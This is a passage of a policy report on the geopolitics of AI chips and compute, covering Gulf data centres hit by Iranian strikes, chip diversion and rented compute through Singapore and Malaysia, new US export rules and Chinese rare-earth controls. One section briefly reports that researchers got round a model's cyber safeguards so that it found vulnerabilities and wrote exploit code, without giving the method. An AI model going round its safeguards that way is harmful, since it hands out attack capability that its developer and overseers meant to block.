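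Loss of control over models and chips is a more lasting worry. Running a model in Abu Dhabi means storing its weights there, even if the company trained it in Texas. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights, and the July rule has no equivalent. Both countries are monarchies that tolerate little dissent. According to the Senate Banking Democrats, American intelligence identified an app run by Peng Xiao's earlier company as a tool for spying on its users. The July rule lets Emirati government agencies buy AI chips without a licence. Some limits on military and other uses still apply, but BIS now has fewer chances to ask what the chips are for.

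The Gulf states also face risks when they host American AI services. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) points out that American law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. An American operator can also restrict a service from its head office. An Emirati ministry that uses an American model in Abu Dhabi therefore has jurisdiction over little more than the building.

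### Strikes on data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Amazon's regional cloud services were still disrupted in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

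Iran also named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, as legitimate targets, arguing that they contribute to military action against it. Gupta considers this arguable under the laws of war, since several of the companies supply the US military. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purportedly showing the site of Stargate UAE. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

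Large data centres are hard to defend because they cannot be moved, contain delicate equipment and stop working if an attacker hits their power or cooling supply. Reuters' sources said Emirati officials are therefore redesigning the campus. The first phase will go ahead near the base with added protection. The rest will probably become a network of sites across the country, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive data perhaps inside mountains. G42 says only that work is proceeding as planned and that it keeps the project's details under review.

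Spreading the campus out will cost more. Processors that train one model together exchange data constantly, which is much harder between distant sites, while answering users' questions is easier to split up. A dispersed campus would therefore suit answering questions better than training frontier models. It would also give American monitors more places to watch.

Within five months, the war had made Emirati data centres riskier but had also eased the UAE's chip imports. BIS cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as a reason for the July upgrade.

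### What the Gulf could threaten

The most obvious threat would be to cut off the data centres, but it would have no force yet because the campus has no capacity in service. Even once the campus is running, American companies could probably cope with a cutoff. The UAE framework's 500,000 chips a year are about 2.5 percent of the nearly 20 million processors that the world's memory output could equip each year, on the rough estimate from HBM sales. A company with spare machines elsewhere could redirect its users' requests within hours.

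The host would gain more by seizing the machines. The chips would keep working without US consent, but they would be out of date within a few years and the host would get no replacements. It would also be in a dispute with the United States, which supplies much of its air defence, and Iran has shown that it can hit Emirati data centres. Neither state meets Dylan's third condition for leverage, the ability to withstand escalation.

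The threat of turning to China used to be stronger, which probably helps explain why Washington wanted G42 to choose between the United States and China. The UAE has since given up most of that leverage. Its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, says of American technology, "We are not hedging." Saudi Arabia has made fewer public promises and has a little more room to turn to China, but Humain's plans also depend on Nvidia and AMD.

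A threat to withhold money is more believable, because a fund can invest less without announcing it. American AI companies need enormous sums, and few other governments could invest as much. But the companies can also borrow or sell shares to other investors, and Saudi Arabia is short of cash for its own projects. Some proposals suggest that a host country could also offer its sites in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models.

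Other hosts could partly replace either state. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are the most obvious substitutes for each other, so neither alone is pivotal for an American company that only wants compute in the region. Canada, Norway and Brazil have plentiful hydropower, and Malaysia already hosts large clusters, but none of their governments offers as much power, land and money together. Losing both Gulf states would make American companies' expansion slower and more expensive but would not stop it.

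The UAE is harder to replace in enforcement. Dubai is one of the world's major trading ports, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to help stop sensitive goods from moving on to other buyers. If Emirati customs stopped cooperating, controlled chips could pass through Dubai even if the country had no AI data centres. An international limit on AI would also depend on government cooperation, because inspectors would need permission to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

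## Singapore and Malaysia: trading hubs and rented compute

Singapore and Malaysia, like Dubai, matter because goods pass through them. Singapore has one of the world's busiest container ports, and many technology companies run their Asian sales from the city. It has little spare land or electricity, so developers have put many of the region's largest data centres across a narrow strait, in the Malaysian state of Johor. In both countries, companies buy chips, ship them onwards or rent them out to users elsewhere, including users in China.

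### Diversion and remote access

A company that US rules bar from buying advanced chips can still get compute through a hub, either by diversion or by remote access. Diversion usually involves giving the seller or customs false information about where the hardware is going. With remote access, the company uses the hardware without moving it.

| | Diversion | Remote access |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | Servers or processors | Data and results |
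| Who might notice | Sellers, shipping firms, customs officers | The data-centre operator and anyone who resells its capacity |
| US rules before November 2026 | Licence needed for the hardware | No licence needed for the rental |
| Stopping it once it has begun | Very hard after the hardware arrives | The operator can close the account |

Under US rules, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has needed a licence to receive advanced chips since November 2023, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), a law firm's note. Yet the same subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without a licence. In 2014, BIS had reaffirmed its 2009 opinion on cloud computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. So Chinese companies that rented compute in Southeast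 Asia were mostly doing something the US government had chosen not to forbid.

### Billed in Singapore, installed elsewhere

Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue for the year to January 2025, about $23.7 billion, to Singapore based on where customers received their bills. Its shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent of revenue that year, or under $2.6 billion. Members of the US Congress were by then asking whether Singapore was supplying China.

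A single order can involve several countries, as these invented sales show.

| Buyer | Billed in | Shipped | Installed in | Used from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore office of an American cloud company | Singapore | Taiwan to the United States | United States | Anywhere |
| A university in Singapore | Singapore | Taiwan to Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| A Malaysian data centre that buys through a Singapore distributor | Singapore | Taiwan to Singapore to Malaysia | Malaysia | China, by rental |

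Nearly all of the Nvidia data-centre sales billed to Singapore seem to be to customers based elsewhere. Nvidia said in August 2025 that US-based customers accounted for more than 99 percent of the data-centre compute revenue it billed to Singapore in its latest quarter. Singapore's government told parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue.

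Nvidia delivers many processors to server makers in Taiwan and elsewhere, so its count of shipments to Singapore probably leaves out processors that arrive there inside another company's servers. The shipping share may therefore understate how many processors pass through Singapore, while the billing share greatly overstates how many are installed there. Even one percent of that year's revenue was $1.3 billion, enough to buy about 43,000 processors at $30,000 each.

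### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia. US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The renting and the suspected diversion are separate matters, though news coverage often conflates them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, some of it for chips that may have gone to China.

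The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean officers checked Megaspeed's sites together and interviewed one of its executives. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry.

BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, about seventeen months after those checks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Tang reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it is hard to know whether the delay let more chips through.

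The listing covers three companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. BIS will presume that it should deny any licence to supply them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. It did not say that any diversion had taken place, and it doesn't need to show that to list a company. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that American and Singaporean investigators are still working on the case.

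On 8 December the US Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, adding him to an existing case against two former officials of the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. They also allege that the scheme deceived US inspectors after the servers had left, and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

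Each of the three defendants faces three conspiracy counts: breaking export control law, smuggling and defrauding the United States. The case concerns more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). At the usual eight processors per server, that would be more than 8,000. Megaspeed is not a defendant, though the indictment alleges that it played a role. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

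The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it did "lawful business". CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has also hired an American law firm to count its processors and check its compliance. Megaspeed is paying for this count while under investigation. The count could still answer many questions if the law firm matches each processor's serial number to Nvidia's records and publishes the result, but it would not show who had been using the processors.

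### The US rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026. Unusually, officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). Under its text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirms was 19 November. Press reports differ on the effective date, and some say the rule took effect immediately.

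The rule adds two licence requirements, one based on how a buyer will use the chips and one based on their destination. The use requirement applies worldwide. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large volume of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers.

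Under the destination requirement, advanced chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the destination requirement, so an American cloud company still needs a licence to serve a large Chinese customer from Malaysia.

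| Sale of 1,000 Nvidia H100s | New licence needed? |
|---|---|
| To a Malaysian operator in Johor, for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| To an American cloud company in Johor, for Malaysian customers | No, but the exporter must report |
| To an American cloud company in Johor, for a Chinese company that trains models | Yes, because of the use |
| To a Norwegian operator in Norway, for the same Chinese company | Yes, because of the use |

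A "large volume" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, which would fill 95 eight-chip servers. The number is the same for the H100, which has the same processor but less memory. The newer Nvidia B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach the threshold.

This is far below what a frontier developer uses. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for training, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's law. The low threshold covers Chinese companies that run or adapt large models as well as those that train them. BIS also counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't count several small sites separately.

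BIS still does not treat renting out compute as an export, and controls the chips instead. If a data centre begins to serve a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived, the owner or operator needs a licence for a "transfer", even though the chips have not moved. The requirement also applies to American chips in foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals to Chinese companies are open to legal challenge. A bill that has passed the House of Representatives would explicitly add remote access to US export control law, giving BIS a stronger legal basis.

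Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule gives this time to data centres, although Johnson describes it as time for companies with pending chip sales. Goods already in transit get a separate 30 days under certain conditions. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in its export rules.

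### What Singapore and Malaysia can enforce

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers the export, transit and brokering of goods on a list based on multilateral regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Those regimes' lists do not include the US thresholds for AI chips, and ministers have said Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. Officials have instead relied on laws against deception. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the goods. The government said the case involved about $390 million in transactions and that the servers had gone on to Malaysia.

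Singapore has since widened its inquiries. In November 2026 the government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations" about servers that were sent to Malaysia and may have then gone elsewhere. Prosecutors also charged a Chinese national over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. These laws suit typical diversion cases, which involve a false statement. Singapore would find it harder to prosecute an exporter who told the truth and broke only American rules.

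Malaysia's formal rules go further. Since July 2025, it has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin, with at least 30 days' notice. This gives officials a chance to stop a shipment even if its papers are truthful. They are now investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary has since left the country. Malaysia's trade ministry says the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls".

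Export permits do not cover rented compute, because the chips stay in the country. On 12 November Malaysia's government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of advanced chips, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. Such a law could require operators to tell a Malaysian regulator who their customers are. At present Washington gets that information mainly from the operators and chip sellers.

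Both governments have their own reasons to enforce. Singapore depends on trade and on its reputation for accurate paperwork, and it wants to be a place where both the US and China can do business. Malaysia wants American cloud companies to keep building there. Neither wants China, a very large trading partner for both, to see it as an agent of US policy, which may be why they describe these cases as breaches of their own laws.

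### What the rule does to data-centre investment

Johor had almost no data centres in 2019, but by 2024 it had about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity in operation, under construction or planned. Singapore helped cause this growth by pausing approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022 and rationing them afterwards. In 2023 and 2024, the American companies Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google announced investments in Malaysia totalling about $17 billion. Chinese companies also became large tenants.

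Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, expects the US restrictions to reduce demand for AI computing at both existing and new data centres in the region. iNews24 reports that he told Bloomberg Malaysia could suffer most and that Thailand and Indonesia could also be affected. He spoke before BIS published the final text, and three weeks under the rule is too short a time to test his forecast. Gigabyte's paused orders from the region are one early sign of weaker demand.

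The two licence requirements should affect investment differently. The use requirement won't drive Malaysia's large Chinese tenants to a rival host, since they would need the same licence in Norway or Japan. Some of their demand will probably return to China and run on Chinese chips, and some operators will apply for licences. But the destination requirement puts Malaysian companies at a disadvantage. YTL, a Malaysian group with an Nvidia-equipped site in Johor, now needs a licence for advanced chips that an American cloud company nearby can import after its supplier files a report. If BIS is slow with applications, the American share of the region's compute will grow, and Washington will have more say over how people there use it.

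### Whether the controls depend on the hubs

US agents have no power to search a warehouse in Singapore or arrest anyone in Johor. As of 2025, BIS reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. American agents could check Megaspeed's sites because Singaporean officers went with them, and a conviction in either country will need customs records that only the local authorities can compel. In that sense, export controls fail without Singaporean and Malaysian officers and courts, at least once the hardware has left the seller.

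How much one hub can achieve by itself depends on whether smugglers have a choice of route. The catch rates below are invented.

| Singapore stops | Malaysia stops | Gets through if every shipment crosses both | Gets through if smugglers choose the weaker hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% |

Better checks in Singapore help a great deal if every shipment crosses both countries, but if smugglers can choose between them, the checks achieve nothing until Malaysia matches them. The suspicions about Megaspeed involve servers that crossed both countries, but smugglers have other routes. *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) describes a Taiwanese case in which authorities stopped 56 servers because of problems with their documents, while another 74 reached China.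 Paperwork checks work, but Taiwan still had a gap despite its much longer experience of export controls than Malaysia's. BIS named five countries at once, acting as though smugglers can choose their route.

Washington can also do a great deal before chips reach a hub. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed without Singapore's help, and the new destination licences let BIS refuse a sale before anything ships. The slowest part of the Megaspeed affair was in Washington. These US powers matter most for new sales. They do little about hardware already in the region or buyers who lie on licence applications, and the United States needs local inspectors for both.

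It is uncertain how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the middle estimate would add substantially to what Chinese developers can buy legally. Smuggled hardware is worth less to them now that BIS licenses some H200-class sales to China, so the newer Blackwell chips matter most. TSMC and Nvidia still keep most advanced processors from Chinese buyers, so the hubs can't undo the main effect of the controls, but they do determine how much gets around them.

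The hubs' governments are less necessary for controlling remote access. An operator in Johor that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to obey BIS, whatever Malaysian law requires. That reason is weaker for an operator that is satisfied with its current chips or expects never to get another licence. Only a government that can enter its data centre and read its customer records could police such an operator.

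None of this gives Singapore or Malaysia much leverage over Washington. If either stopped cooperating, BIS could tighten export licensing for that whole country, and American cloud companies might take their next projects elsewhere. Malaysia assembles and tests about 13 percent of the world's chips, but most are ordinary chips, and American companies such as Intel own some of the largest plants.

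## How Washington and Beijing press supplier states

Whether a middle power can use a chokepoint by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or memory depends largely on whether the United States or China could retaliate with something worse. Every supplier and host state covered so far would struggle to withstand American retaliation, and most are also exposed to Chinese retaliation.

### Structural power and the last move

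Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished relational power, the ability to make another state do something, from structural power, the ability to set the conditions under which other states act. She placed structural power in four areas: security, production, finance and knowledge. In production, it means deciding what gets made, by whom and how. Strange thought this power tends to go to "information-rich occupations", because their work determines what everyone further along the chain can make.

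Dylan applies this to chips. The leading chip designers are American, and so is most of the software they use. ASML's machines run on their chips, so the machines contain American designs even though Dutch engineers assemble them around German optics. This gives Washington a legal claim over the machines and a way to stop ASML from building more. Dylan calls this "escalation dominance", meaning that at each stage of a dispute Washington can escalate in a way that hurts the other side more.

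Retaliation could deter the Dutch halt in EUV shipments from the earlier example, which would cost the Netherlands 10 units and the United States 8, over a concession worth 20 to the Dutch and 5 to the Americans. If Washington could respond with tariffs that cost the Netherlands another 15 and the United States another 2, the Dutch would lose 25 to gain 20 and would have no reason to start. But they would have to believe that Washington would retaliate. The United States would lose 10 in a full dispute and only 5 by conceding, so the Dutch might gamble that Washington would give in first.

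American patents and parts work best for controlling what allies sell to China. If Washington wants to stop ASML from selling there, it can withhold Cymer's lasers for those machines with little harm to itself. But if the Dutch were withholding EUV machines from American customers, cutting off Cymer's light sources would also stop the machines that TSMC needs to make American processors. Dylan expects such a dispute to end in "mutually assured destruction at best". To punish an ally for an embargo, Washington would do better to apply pressure outside the chip supply chain.

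### Levers outside the chip supply chain

| Lever | What Washington could do | Most exposed | Drawback for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Raise duties on chips, cars or machinery | Japan, South Korea, Germany, Taiwan | American buyers pay more |
| Security | Delay arms sales, move troops, cast doubt on a guarantee | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Gulf states | Rivals may see an opening |
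| Finance | Cut a company or bank off from dollar payments | Any large exporter | Others look for ways to avoid the dollar |
| AI models and cloud services | Suspend foreign access | Nearly every state | American companies lose customers |

Tariffs are the easiest of these tools to use, because a president can raise them in steps and lift them later in exchange for concessions. The Supreme Court ruled against the "reciprocal" tariffs, but Section 232 still allows tariffs on national security grounds. Washington can also link tariffs to export controls. Taiwan's 2026 trade agreement caps tariffs and is the basis for Taipei's plan to align with US export rules.

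Security is the most powerful lever and the hardest to use openly. Taiwan depends on American arms whether or not they come up in talks about chips. But the lever weakens when allies doubt American protection, because they then have less to lose by refusing an American request. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that unexpected tariffs and the demand that Denmark surrender Greenland had already led many governments to see American behaviour as erratic.

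### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Washington's first known move to cut off foreign access to an AI model came in June 2026. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who used it to find and fix software flaws.

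On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the order. Its terms are therefore known mainly from Anthropic's account. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

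The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If it is right, foreigners could still get elsewhere what the order denied them, at least for this technique.

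Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government expanded early access to future models. A group of American organisations regained access first, when the government approved Mythos 5 for them on 26 June. Shortly before Washington imposed the controls, the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency.

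European politicians took these 18 days as a warning about depending on foreign AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, treated the episode as a matter of defence, because the most capable models are now used in drones and cyber security. According to Tom's Hardware, many leaders avoided naming the United States and said only that any government might block access.

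*Dependence Day?*, a paper on the website of France's AI and digital council (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), interprets the order as an extension of the China containment policy behind the chip controls, with only incidental effects on Europe. This fits the facts better than the view that Washington was threatening its allies, because Washington asked foreign governments for nothing in return and the order also cut off American users.

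Even so, the episode showed how quickly cutting off access to models takes effect. Halting shipments of lithography machines takes a year or more to reduce a customer's compute, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost its models the same day. The damage was limited because they could switch to an older or rival model. Control over access will give Washington more leverage if the best American models pull further ahead of the alternatives, or if companies learn to check users' nationality, which would let Washington cut off one country without cutting off Americans.

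Europe is a long way from having replacements. On 3 June the European Commission had already proposed tripling the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Britain has announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that no domestic model competes with Fable 5. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and question whether a gap of a few percentage points justifies an all-out race. Smaller models would suit many hospitals and ministries, but probably not the cyber defenders who wanted Mythos 5.

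More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the June order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. It also argues that no credible export control regime for frontier AI will work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The order is evidence against the broadest version of that claim, because it took effect within hours without allied help. But allied help still matters for keeping rivals from getting the chips to train equivalent models.

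### China's rare-earth controls

Beijing's strongest leverage is over raw materials. China does most of the refining of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that chipmakers use mainly in magnets and sputtering targets. The magnets drive precise motors in chipmaking tools, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help them keep their strength when hot. Several rare earths go into sputtering targets, blocks of metal from which a machine knocks atoms loose to coat a wafer.

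| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licences for exports of certain rare earths, in response to US tariffs |
| 9 October 2025 | Much wider controls, including on some goods made abroad |
| November 2025 | One-year pause of the October controls; the April licences stay |
| 9 November 2026 | Pause extended to 10 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 rules copied the American approach to foreign-made goods. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required a Chinese licence for listed goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value, or if the maker had used Chinese technology for refining or magnet-making. The first test resembles the US de minimis rule and the second the foreign direct product rule. The notice also applied to companies at least half owned by a company on China's control lists. Washington had adopted a similar ownership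 rule ten days earlier.

The 0.1 percent threshold would be $4,000 worth of Chinese rare earths for a $4 million etching tool made in South Korea, and $200,000 for a $200 million lithography machine. The rare earths in the lithography machine might be worth less than that, but the magnets and motors that go into it would exceed 0.1 percent far more easily on their own. A Japanese firm that made them with Chinese dysprosium would need Beijing's permission to send them to the Netherlands, and would have to give the buyer a declaration about their content.

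Beijing singled out the chip industry for special review. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory with at least 256 layers, on the equipment and materials for such chips, and on AI research with potential military uses. Geopolitechs finds these descriptions almost identical to those in US controls, though the October 2022 US rule set its limits at 16 nanometres and 128 layers.

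The October rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December and never took full effect. The April licences did more immediate damage. Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets, and the European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) found that the controls had harmed EU industry and that its weaknesses would be hard to fix.

The threat of the October rules was enough to change American policy. In exchange for the pause, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its rule on companies owned by listed firms, according to Jones Day (2025). Washington also dropped a threatened 100 percent tariff and extended a pause on some existing tariffs, according to Fortune (2025). Beijing kept the April licensing system, according to FDD (2025), a Washington research group, and it can bring back the October rules at short notice.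 AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the latest extension lasts only two months while the two governments negotiate a longer trade deal.

The truce between Washington and Beijing did not protect Japan. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods for Japanese military use, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. Such goods make up an estimated 40 percent of Chinese exports to Japan, according to Bloomberg's *Xi Is Testing Japan’s Ties With Trump in Latest Trade Battle* (2026), though most presumably go to civilian buyers. Japan has sought other sources of rare earths since China restricted supplies in 2010, yet it still gets about 60 percent of its rare earth imports from China, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Japan condemns China’s dual-use export ban as rare earth curbs loom* (2026).

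### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that control electric currents in cars and appliances. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe but has long relied on a plant in Dongguan, China, to cut and package them, so its European and Chinese operations depend on each other.

Wingtech, which owns Nexperia, was on the US Entity List. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which brought in Nexperia, according to Caixin Global (2025). The next day the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law, citing poor governance at Nexperia and risks to Europe's supply. On 1 October an Amsterdam court, acting on a request from Nexperia's European managers, suspended its chief executive, Zhang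 Xuezheng, who controls Wingtech, and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee.

How far American pressure caused the Dutch move is disputed. Dutch ministers have denied acting on American instructions, but the timing suggests some American influence, and American officials had warned the Dutch government months earlier that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. The Dutch economy ministry also wrote to the court on the day the court suspended Zhang, though the minister, Vincent Karremans, later denied any role in the ruling. Wingtech's appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court rests partly on that state involvement, according to Sterling (2025).

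On 4 October Beijing banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its distributors from exporting certain components, according to another timeline by Caixin Global (2025). Two weeks later the Dutch head office stopped paying Chinese staff and cut off their computer access, and the Chinese unit broke away. Carmakers ran short of chips that often cost a few cents each, and Honda stopped work at a plant in Mexico. As with photoresist, the chips' price is a poor guide to the damage a shortage can do.

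Talks between China and the United States brought relief. After Washington agreed on 30 October to suspend its ownership rule for a year, Beijing let the Chinese plants resume exports, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. The trade publication Just Auto reports that China still tied stable supply to a settlement of the court case.

Although the government gave way, the court ordered a full investigation of Nexperia in February 2026 and kept Zhang out, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. In August the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three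 other defendants, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed managers are looking for new investors and adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China.

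Both sides have lost a good deal. Nexperia has in effect lost its Chinese subsidiaries, and Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Beijing got the Dutch government to back down in under seven weeks but could not get a Dutch court to do the same. The Netherlands could have withheld ASML's machines and repairs from China, but there is no public sign that it threatened to. Such a threat would have sacrificed one of ASML's largest markets to protect a maker of cheap chips, and Beijing could have responded by restricting rare earth exports.

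### Why American reversals weaken requests for restraint

Washington's ownership rule gave the Dutch a strong reason to act against Wingtech. Six weeks later, Washington suspended the rule to settle its own dispute with Beijing, leaving the Dutch government and the court to deal with the consequences.

Washington has also tightened and then loosened its controls on processors. In 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and later reversed the decision. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review. President Trump had already announced that the US government would take 25 percent of the proceeds from their sale.

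Under the January rule, a seller must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or use factory capacity that American buyers need. Sales to China can't exceed half of sales to American buyers. Each shipment must leave from the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample, and the buyer must have checks against unauthorised remote use of the chips. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Johor.

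An ally that Washington asks to give up sales to China has to estimate how long the policy will last. Suppose the ally would lose €2 billion a year and gain security it values at €3 billion a year, but only if Washington keeps its own controls. If the ally thinks there is a 60 percent chance of that, the expected benefit is €1.8 billion a year, which is less than the loss, so the ally should refuse. It should agree only if the chance is above two-thirds. The ally may also lose those customers permanently to Chinese toolmakers.

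The United States can reasonably defend selling chips to China while withholding the tools to make them. A processor wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years, while a lithography machine helps China make its own processors for decades, so the policy could keep China dependent. American toolmakers also lose sales. But allied governments can see that the permitted trade mainly benefits American chip designers and the US Treasury, while the banned trade includes the main products of ASML and Tokyo Electron. A Dutch trade minister will find this distinction hard to explain to parliament if ASML cuts jobs because of the controls.

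### When the United States does not get its way

Washington would have less leverage over foreign suppliers if they replaced American parts. Some US officials feared this when they held back from using the foreign direct product rule against the Dutch. The best precedent is satellites. In 1999 the United States began applying weapons export controls to commercial satellites, and the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by selling a satellite without controlled American parts, so that Chinese rockets could launch it. Congress relaxed the law more than a decade later, after American manufacturers had complained of lost business.

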